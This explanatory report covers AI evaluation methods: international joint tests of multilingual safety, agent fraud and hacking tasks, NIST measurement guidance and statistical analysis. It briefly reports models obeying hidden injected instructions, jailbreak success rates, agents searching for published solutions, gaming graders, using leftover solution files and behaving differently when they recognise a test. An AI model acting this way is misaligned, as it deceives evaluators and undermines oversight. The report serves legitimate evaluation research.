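The judge's most common error was to accept an opening warning as enough, even when the response went on to give the harmful information. It also missed 159 of the 376 refusals that the Japanese annotators counted. Canadian annotators noticed the same problem in Farsi, where a model tends to explain before refusing, while the judge detected refusals only at the start of a response.

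The human labels used to check the judge were not a firm reference, though, and nobody had measured their repeatability. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Several other languages had only one annotator. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while labeling, which probably raised their agreement with the judge.

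What the test measured was not always clear. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its score is little evidence of its safety in Cantonese. Some Telugu responses were counted as harmless because they made no sense. In French, a model passed a jailbreaking test because it decoded the secret message incorrectly. Translation also changed the meaning of some prompts. The English word "forge", applied to someone's handwriting, became the Malay word for "copy", which sounds innocent. For a Canadian annotator, a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test safety, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough and that prompts need adapting to each culture.

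The exercise also did not report the repeatability and reproducibility figures that the pilot lacked, although its repeated tests could have provided them. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the runs "sufficiently consistent", but Vij and colleagues give no numbers to support this and take all the main results from single runs. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems with nearly the same settings. The Japanese team reports some of its results, including that jailbreaking attempts on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, but no table compares either country's results with Singapore's.

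On 48 prompts from a Japanese dataset about private and sensitive information, one model gave 44 acceptable responses in Japanese (91.7%) and 43 in English (89.6%). The Japanese team took this as a tentative sign of safer behaviour in Japanese, but the sample was small and the difference was one response.

### Agents: fraud and leaks

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a file search, so it can carry out a task in several steps. The Network published its exercise on agents at a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

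Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This half had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which were the previous ten without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. Most tasks came from existing benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent sent stolen funds to a fraudster. Singapore ran a larger closed model (A) and a smaller open one (B), and two other models (C and D) judged the results. The other institutes translated the tasks and tools and annotated their own languages.

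The criterion for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse. In other tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent read contained a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. The remaining tasks were harmless but vague or risky, and the agent passed by completing them safely or asking for clarification.

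Model A passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B 23%. The institutes warn against reading much into these averages. In Kiswahili, for instance, Model A passed 39% of the fraud tasks with a malicious user and all 13 of those with a hidden instruction, so its average for fraud doesn't reflect its performance on either kind of task. French annotators recommended reporting each kind separately.

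The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent that could not use its tools failed a harmless task without doing anything dangerous, and could pass a task with a hidden instruction because it was unable to follow the instruction. The Canadian team believed this explained some of the good results in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A few agents also produced text describing the task as a simulation, at least twice for Model A in English and five times for Model B, so they may behave differently with real accounts.

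Humans and AI judges disagreed more over these tasks than they had over conversations. The disagreement rate ranged by language from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D, with averages of about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the AI judges were too lenient. Some of their errors came from misclassifying the task. In one case, both judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The organisers already knew which tasks were malicious, so the French institute wrote a judging prompt that left out this classification step and tried it on one model as a proof of concept.

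The organisers had learned from the previous exercise and kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet, but the annotators still differed. On a group of 25 harmless tasks in English, Japan reported that Model B passed seven (28%), while Australia reported three (12%). There was apparently only one English run to annotate. A gap that large between annotators makes it hard to tell how much of the judges' disagreement came from the judges' own errors.

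### Agents: hacking

The UK institute led the cybersecurity half of the tests, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two open models, E and F, tasks that require breaking into or decoding something to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 such tasks at a professional level, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 11% of Cybench and 68% of Intercode, and Model F solved about 8% and 57%.

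Each agent attempted every task ten times, so the results give some information about repeatability, which was poor for individual tasks. On Intercode, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so on 39. A laboratory that tried each task once could easily get a different list of solved tasks when it repeated the test, even if the total stayed much the same. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty levelled off after five attempts. They probably mean the spread between attempts, because the standard error of an average keeps shrinking, by about 30% between five attempts and ten.

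The institutes then changed one setting at a time and fitted a hierarchical statistical model, which groups tasks by benchmark and estimates each setting's effect and its uncertainty. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely increased successes. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but it had mostly been repeating itself.

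Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affected only one model, but the report is inconsistent about which one. In the detailed results, Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest. The list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI repeated this in its summary. The key findings probably swap the two labels, since several separate analyses in the report point to Model E. Seah and colleagues suspect that Model F was less sensitive because other settings already stopped it from choosing unlikely words. If so, a standard would have to fix those settings as well as the temperature to make two tests equivalent.

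Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is possible before testing, and considering whether to exclude results from tasks that repeatedly hit such faults. They also recommend running a quick trial to choose settings for each model, and setting the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping.

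These lessons are useful for anyone writing a test method, but the exercise adds little on reproducibility. The three institutes ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, but the published results do not separate the baseline by institute. Each institute then varied different settings. The statistical model has no term for the laboratory, so a difference between two institutes could look like the effect of a setting. Dividing the work this way let the institutes try more settings in the time they had, but they did not learn whether they would have got the same answers.

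### Who runs the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) criticise the same division of labour in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, money and model access it needs. They used the published reports to record what each of the ten members did in each exercise, which produced 29 records.

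In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada are the only members not documented as having run models in any of them. Kenya's role in the design grew from annotating Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring framework. Four institutes made substantial design contributions to the third exercise without leading it, and all of them except Kenya ran models. Canada is a rich country with a similar record, so Adan and colleagues conclude that national income alone does not explain the pattern.

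The paper notes that the records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative, and that an undocumented task may still have taken place. It also acknowledges that its link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

Adan and colleagues add that the AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of people with the least control over the judges. They do not claim that one caused the other, and the wider evidence for a connection is mixed. Seah and colleagues also found the most disagreement in those three languages in most categories. But Australia, which ran models in both later exercises, reports disagreement rates as high or higher in its team's chapter on Mandarin. The rates were 34% on fraud and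 52% on leaks for Model C, and 45% and 65% for Model D, partly because of cases that the human annotators could not score. In the second exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement.

The case for letting more institutes run the models holds regardless of the judges. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work, so that each can evaluate AI on its own terms. A standards committee would want much the same, because an institute that only annotates transcripts from Singapore's computers cannot help measure reproducibility.

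Adan and colleagues found no fourth Network exercise published up to October 2026 that could do so. The Network continued work on written guidance at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

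## NIST's measurement guidance and the consortium behind it

In the joint tests, the institutes found that apparently minor choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the limit on a model's output, could change a score by several points. In 2026, NIST published four documents on how to make such choices and what to report about them.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
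| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft of January; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Published in February |
| AI 200-2 | Building an evaluation to suit one organisation | Draft of August; comments closed on 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI improves people's performance | Draft of November; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

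All four are voluntary guidance, not formal standards, but they could gain some force through government purchasing. An agency that wrote AI 800-2 into a contract, for example, would make it binding on that supplier. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on NIST to publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and NIST (2026) told its outside advisers in March that AI 800-2 was part of its response. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.

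### CAISI's open questions

Writing good guidance requires knowing which problems remain unsolved. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, presents CAISI's first list of open questions, in ten groups under three headings.

The first heading is validity. Evaluators often report a model's accuracy on mathematics problems as if it measured mathematical reasoning, but there is no agreed way to show when that inference is justified. Related questions are how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and when an evaluator can trust an AI model to grade another one. The Network's institutes encountered the grading problem in both of their later exercises.

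The second heading covers interpreting results: how to state uncertainty, what human performance to compare a model with, how to compare models with each other, and what a report should contain. The third covers measurement in real settings, including whether AI helps people do physical tasks such as biology lab work.

Research on these questions is at very different stages. Statisticians have good methods for much of the uncertainty problem, so a committee could begin writing about it now. Settling how well a test predicts harm after release will require years of data on what released models did. The 2026 documents mostly deal with the easier questions, which is sensible for NIST, but they make little progress on the validity problem.

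### AI 800-2, step by step

CAISI released the first draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. In an automated benchmark evaluation, software gives a model or an agent a set of tasks and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's main readers as technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside testing organisations. The practices come from CAISI's experience testing advanced models with American developers, and from measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

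Evaluators first write down their objective, meaning the ability they want to measure and how they will use the result, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. For the hypothetical virology laboratory, the ability is giving a novice practical help, and evaluators might use the result to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. For high-stakes risks, evaluators may need to know a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average. CAISI considers measuring worst-case behaviour an emerging practice.

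Next, evaluators choose a benchmark and record whether it measures the objective directly or is a stand-in for it. They would record the virology exam as a stand-in, which would make this weakness harder to hide but wouldn't make the exam more valid. CAISI considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less suitable for subjective judgements or work that involves people. The exam meets those conditions, but the task it stands in for, helping someone in a laboratory, does not.

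The third step is to design the protocol, meaning the test's procedures and settings. CAISI's principles for this include making results comparable between models, reflecting real use, controlling costs and getting good performance out of the model. These principles can conflict. For instance, tuning a prompt to one model gets better performance out of it but makes it harder to compare with others.

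CAISI singles out internet access as an especially important setting because it lets a model look up the answers. NIST reports that when CAISI studied transcripts of agents at work, it found models that had searched for published solutions, which CAISI calls solution contamination, and others that had exploited gaps in the scoring, which it calls grader gaming.

Evaluators then run the test, track the results and look for bugs. Unlike Singapore in the pilot, a laboratory working alone has no second score that could reveal a bug, so it needs to check transcripts routinely, even when its score looks plausible.

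In the analysis, evaluators state the score's uncertainty as a standard error or a confidence interval. CAISI identifies two additive sources of variation: the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of test questions. It also warns that the prompt format or task conditions may shift the result in ways the analysis does not capture. On the pilot's reading test, for example, the differences between prompts were much larger than the uncertainties the institutes reported.

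Finally, evaluators publish the details of the test and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. CAISI suggests considering results for individual questions as well as totals, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

By 5 December 2026, eight months after comments closed, NIST had not announced a final version of AI 800-2. In July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the January draft.

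### What commenters disputed

CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received, so the known objections come from people who posted their own letters. The commenters discussed here want the draft to cover more, but none of them opposes it as a whole.

Researchers at Princeton argued that CAISI had concentrated on what models can do and neglected how dependably they do it. Suppose two agents each complete about 70 of 100 tasks in a single run. One always completes the same 70, while the other has a 70% chance of completing each task. Over five runs, the first agent would complete 70 of the tasks every time, but the second would complete only about 17 of them every time, since 0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.17. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail any task.

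Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this with tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs and deliberate changes to the wording of tasks basic requirements. In the draft, CAISI treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, which is hard to justify for a quick comparison of chatbots. The researchers have the better case for an agent that can issue refunds or delete files. They also found that wrong answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy, because an agent that is confident in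 a right answer looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups focused on what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA had tested the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and steering. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators set the objective and chose the benchmark, because even a careful test with the wrong objective would miss discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) therefore calls for explicit tests of discrimination, stricter practices for uses such as lending and criminal justice, and new benchmarks for those fields.

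The groups want NIST to make certain assessments mandatory, which voluntary guidance cannot do. Their proposals also seem to have poor political prospects, since the AI Action Plan calls on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. But two of NFHA's practical findings apply to any evaluation that uses an AI judge. A developer can break the test by withdrawing the judge model, and people who checked the raw data found faults that automatic scoring had missed.

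In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asked for advice on evaluations that support certification and insurance decisions. Certifiers need a threshold to decide whether a product passes, and a list of good practices doesn't provide one. NIST had already listed conformity assessment among the topics that need more work before standardization.

### AI 800-3: two kinds of accuracy

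CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February 2026. It addresses a confusion in most reports of benchmark scores between two things that a score such as 70% can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on exactly those test questions, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. AI 800-3 explains that the two may differ and that evaluators have to calculate the uncertainty of each differently.

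For example, suppose the laboratory gives the model all 100 questions on the virology exam several times and finds that it has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Two kinds of variation lie behind this average. The variance *within* questions reflects the model's inconsistency when it meets the same question again. For a question with chance p it is p(1 − p), and here it averages

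0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15

The variance *between* questions reflects the fact that some are harder than others:

0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06

With n questions and K trials of each, the squared standard errors (SE) are

benchmark accuracy: SE² = 0.15 / (nK)

generalized accuracy: SE² = 0.06 / n + 0.15 / (nK)

The second formula has an extra term because the laboratory might have drawn an easier or harder set of 100 questions. Benchmark accuracy does not need this term because its question set is fixed.

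| Trials per question | Benchmark accuracy, 95% interval | Generalized accuracy, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% ± 7.6 | 70% ± 9.0 |
| 10 | 70% ± 2.4 | 70% ± 5.4 |
| 100 | 70% ± 0.8 | 70% ± 4.9 |

Repeating a benchmark's questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but the uncertainty in generalized accuracy levels off at about plus or minus five percentage points. Only adding questions can reduce it further. Similarly, repeating measurements within a laboratory does not remove the laboratory bias described in ISO 5725.

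Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of n. With one trial per question, this gives the ± 9.0 in the table. NIST accepts that interval for generalized accuracy but finds it too wide for benchmark accuracy. The uncertainties in the Network's pilot seem to have come from the same formula, so they described generalized accuracy.

The choice can change a conclusion. If a second model with similar variation scores 75% over ten trials, its lead on the benchmark is nearly three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. For the wider population of questions, the lead is only 1.3 standard errors if the evaluator treats the two results as independent. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, since both answered the same questions and probably did poorly on many of the same ones. NIST also found pairs of real models that differed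 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The mixed model

Averages and standard errors require few assumptions. NIST also tried a method that assumes more and can be more precise, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, a GLMM for benchmark results is

log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = θ_j − b_i

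Here p_ij is the chance that AI model j answers question i correctly, θ_j is the model's ability, and b_i is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The equation is *linear* because it adds and subtracts its terms, and *generalized* because it does so on the log-odds scale. It is *mixed* because it treats ability as a fixed effect, with a separate number for each AI model, and difficulty as a random effect. This means the evaluator treats the questions as draws from a population, usually a bell-shaped one.

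In the virology example, an ability of 1.1 reproduces the figures. An easy question with difficulty −1.1 gives log-odds of 2.2, or a 90% chance of a correct answer. A hard one with difficulty 1.5 gives −0.4, or 40%. A question of difficulty zero would give 75%, which is higher than the model's average of 70%, so an evaluator must calculate generalized accuracy by averaging the chances over the whole population of difficulties, rather than using the chance on a typical question. The difficulties in this example also form two clumps instead of the bell curve usually assumed, which an evaluator could see by plotting the estimated difficulties.

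NIST applied the method to 22 advanced language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple average had the widest intervals, repeated trials narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further.

Chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to these estimates, either because different things are hard for models and people or because the labels were poor.

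The GLMM also separates inconsistency from difficulty, which partly addresses the Princeton objection. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consisted of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. An overall score would hide this difference. A developer who knows about it can look for the particular tables that cause trouble.

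The weak point of generalized accuracy is the population of questions it refers to. Benchmark developers rarely draw their questions at random from a larger set. They write some, collect others and discard those that seem too easy. The population is therefore undefined, and a narrow interval around generalized accuracy can make the estimate seem more reliable than it is.

A standard on AI testing could usefully include the laboratory term that the Network's 2025 agent tests lacked. An evaluator could add c_k, the bias of laboratory k, to the right-hand side of the equation. The variance of c_k would correspond, on the log-odds scale, to the between-laboratory variance in ISO 5725.

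### Uplift studies

CAISSI's draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, addresses the virology laboratory's real question more directly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft on 24 November under the title *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which uses "SI", the government's new term for AI.

Uplift is how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that uplift studies are typically randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give one group access to the AI, set both the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at the task.

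Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with AI and 45 succeed, while 30 of another 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.068

so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. Halving its width would take 800 participants instead of 200. With a benchmark, more trials are mostly a matter of computing costs. Here each trial is a person who has to come to a laboratory, perhaps for weeks.

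This also makes interlaboratory comparisons hard to interpret. Even if two laboratories used the same method and recruited from the same population, their results would differ by up to 19 points in 95% of cases. Researchers could easily mistake that difference for a fault in the method, or overlook a real fault.

People are also poor reference samples. A laboratory can ask a model the same question a hundred times, starting afresh each time, but a person who repeats a task is no longer new to it. Participants vary in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice, so a result from 2026 may not hold for similar people a year later.

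It is also difficult to decide which tools the comparison group can use. If its members can use a search engine that displays AI answers, the study measures the advantage of one AI over another. Barring them from such search engines means measuring the advantage over conditions that few people still work in. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to different uplift figures for the same model. Another difficulty is that a developer may update the model during a long study.

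Researchers have begun to propose rules for such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from a framework with four kinds of validity: whether the AI caused the difference, whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the task represents the ability of interest, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. It adds a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification, and turns these into 33 guidelines worded as requirements, with reasons and instructions for each. A standards committee could reuse text in that form fairly easily, but the proposal has no official status.

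Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about how they run uplift studies. The emerging solutions they found included shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems with numbered versions, which would help keep the task and software constant across studies and laboratories. These solutions do little about differences between participants, which leaves uplift studies further from a standard than benchmark testing.

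### Custom evaluations and hidden test data

AI 200-2 starts from the needs of a single organisation. NIST announced the draft on 7 August 2026 under the name TEVV-Athlon, apparently a play on "decathlon". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's testing objectives into its own assessment. The assessment consists of events and tools that produce data on "blocks", each tied to a concept the organisation wants to measure. According to NIST (2026), the method is meant for anything from statistical machine learning to agents and focuses on outcomes in real use.

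A hospital and a bank would rightly build different assessments, but their results would not be comparable. Two organisations could still share the procedure for building an assessment, so a standard based on AI 200-2 would probably be a process standard, like many existing AI standards.

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed for models that developers volunteer. It tests every model on the same hidden data in a closed environment, which is meant to keep test questions out of training data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists three initial tasks, all in image analysis, from quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its road map, NIST envisages a fully automated system with hundreds of tasks, data sets and subject areas, secure enough for some sensitive government data.

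One operator runs every AITE test in the same environment, which avoids many of the differences in prompts and software that caused problems for the Network. AITE cannot show whether another laboratory would get the same result, but it could give other laboratories a reference score. A laboratory that got a very different score for the same model on similar data would have reason to examine its own method.

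### The consortium

NIST does much of this work with outside organisations. It announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and more than 280 companies, universities and other bodies joined. By March 2026 more than 290 organisations had signed the consortium's agreement. Individuals cannot join, but foreign organisations may apply.

Each member normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The government can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the partner. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models. The agreement must name everyone who takes part on a member's behalf, even informally.

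CAISI also has separate agreements with partners including the evaluation group METR, the research organisation RAND and the data company Scale AI. Some of these agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and allow it to share improved versions. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

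On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the larger group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. Its aims now include innovation, AI adoption and the promotion of American technology. FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing move away from safety. That description fits the new name and most of the stated aims, although NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, and NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August.

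| Task group | What it is to produce |
|---|---|
| TEVV zero draft | A preliminary standard on AI testing, for submission to an SDO |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A tool kit for NIST's programme on the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked account of gaps and open questions in evaluation |
| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Ways to reduce false information, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks in intelligence work |
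| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared lessons on measurement in those fields |

The third group continues the work of CAISI's list of open questions, with more people deciding which gaps matter most. Only the first group says it plans to write a text for a standards body. The others will produce tools, templates and findings that could support a standard if somebody later proposes one.

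NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* restricts members' own statements about the consortium to a fixed three-sentence text, though they may share NIST's announcements. Members who plan an opinion article or similar piece are to send NIST a draft for clearance. These restrictions are understandable, since a company might otherwise present membership as a government endorsement. But applying the clearance rule broadly would discourage criticism from the people who know the work best.

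The consortium has not yet taken on an interlaboratory comparison, the kind of experiment VAMAS was built for, and none of its six groups includes one in its stated tasks. The consortium is large and could probably find enough laboratories among its members to estimate how much AI test results vary between them.

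## The Network's shared guide to automated evaluation

While NIST worked on AI 800-2, the Network was writing a guide on the same subject that ten governments could share. The work began at the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, which CAISI hosted and where members held technical workshops with researchers and companies. The members published a first result on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents this result as eight areas of consensus and five open questions.

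The members agreed on guidance in eight areas. Evaluators should set an objective before testing, report their methods fully enough for others to replicate the results, and check quality even when money is short. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match. They should state uncertainties and consider real conditions when designing tests. They should also describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures. Two laboratories could follow the guidance in all eight areas and still get very different scores for the same model.

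The members could not settle whether evaluations should use a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators with few resources should do first, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

UK AISI's account of the list emphasized trust and shared understanding, while NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST added that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including AI 800-2. That seems fair, because the guide that followed refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail at almost every step. The agreement of ten governments is therefore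 weaker evidence for these practices than if each had reached the same conclusions separately.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed the guide. The 20-page guide, *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluations, in which another language model often grades the answers. It is intended for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. The Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and assumes that these evaluators will use existing tests.

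### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator first decides why to run a test, for example to compare two models or to judge how much one could help a hacker. The evaluator then defines the construct precisely, states what the definition leaves out, and measures any components separately. A science test with long, confusing instructions also measures how well a model follows instructions, so a single score would mix that skill with the model's ability in science.

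The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks and records whether each one measures the construct directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts some later outcome. The Network recommends manually reviewing some of the questions and warns against saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart.

Automation can distort this choice, because evaluators may end up measuring abilities that a computer can score easily instead of the one they care about. The Network therefore wants them to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, and to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how closely the two should agree. The Japanese results in the second joint test showed that a high overall rate of agreement can hide many missed harmful responses, so a standard would have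 to specify which kind of agreement counts.

### Fixed scoring and flexible prompts

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test. The Network adopts three of the principles in AI 800-2 for designing it: comparability, realism and cost control. It divides comparability into two parts, scoring answers and generating them.

Scoring should always be the same for every model. If a lenient judge grades one model and a strict judge grades another, the difference between the scores comes partly from the judges. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the question being asked. A company that plans to use one fixed prompt in its product needs to know how each model performs with that prompt. A government that wants to know the most each model can do has to find a prompt that suits each one, because a model that fails with an unsuitable prompt might succeed with a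 better one.

The US and UK institutes made different choices about prompts in the pilot's reading test, and a standard could allow both if it required identical scoring and a statement of which question the evaluator asked. It would also need a rule about how much effort evaluators put into tuning prompts for each model, which the guide lacks. If an evaluator spends a week tuning prompts for one model and an hour on another, the comparison will partly reflect that difference in time. The Network asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, so a reader could at least spot the imbalance.

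### Capability elicitation

The guide is most specific on capability elicitation. The Network considers tuning a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In the earlier virology example, if an evaluator tried 20 equally good prompts once each on the 100 questions, the highest of the 20 scores would on average be about seven points above the model's real accuracy on those questions, because the model's answers vary at random.

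To prevent this, the evaluator divides the questions into three sets. The exploratory set, perhaps two to five questions, is for trying things out by hand. The tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, is for choosing prompts and settings. The evaluation set, the remaining 20 to 30%, is only for the final score, and the evaluator does not look at it during tuning.

With these proportions, a benchmark of 100 questions would have only 20 to 30 left for the final score. A score of 70% on 25 questions has a 95% interval of plus or minus 18 points, twice as wide as on all 100. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and acknowledges that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. In a standard, a minimum number of questions for the final score would work better than percentages.

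Evaluators also need to record many settings, including whether the model's safeguards were on. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests. Two providers can serve the same model with different capabilities if one has compressed its weights or limited how much text the model can process.

The way an evaluator combines repeated attempts can change a result more than any of these settings. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each of five attempts, its average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 83%, and its chance of succeeding in a majority of attempts is 16%. The Network leaves the choice to the evaluator, who should choose a method that fits the construct being measured and report it.

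### Code, runs and bugs

The guide recommends ordinary good software practice for code, which means numbering the versions, building the test from interchangeable parts and documenting it. The evaluator then starts with small runs to catch mistakes before the larger ones. For every run, the evaluator keeps complete logs of both the tested model and any AI judge, records the model version, provider and settings, and labels each log as debugging, tuning or final test.

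Evaluators debug throughout the evaluation. They read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, to find misunderstood instructions, formatting errors, subtle refusals and cheating, such as using a solution file left in the test environment. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and the Network notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

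The guide suggests that evaluators check whether a provider is serving a degraded version of a model by running the exploratory set and comparing the result with the developer's published scores. This check can catch only gross faults, because an undegraded model with an accuracy of 70% will get two or fewer out of five questions right about one time in six. Investigating only large discrepancies also has the same weakness as in the pilot, since an error that brings two scores closer together will probably go undetected.

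### An evaluator at work

Suppose a government hires an evaluator to measure the virology knowledge of two models, X and Y, when each performs at its best. The evaluator defines the construct as answering graduate-level virology questions and notes that this excludes practical help to a novice. The evaluator chooses a benchmark of 600 questions with short written answers. An AI judge grades the models' answers against a rubric (a written scheme for awarding marks), and two virologists check a sample of the grades.

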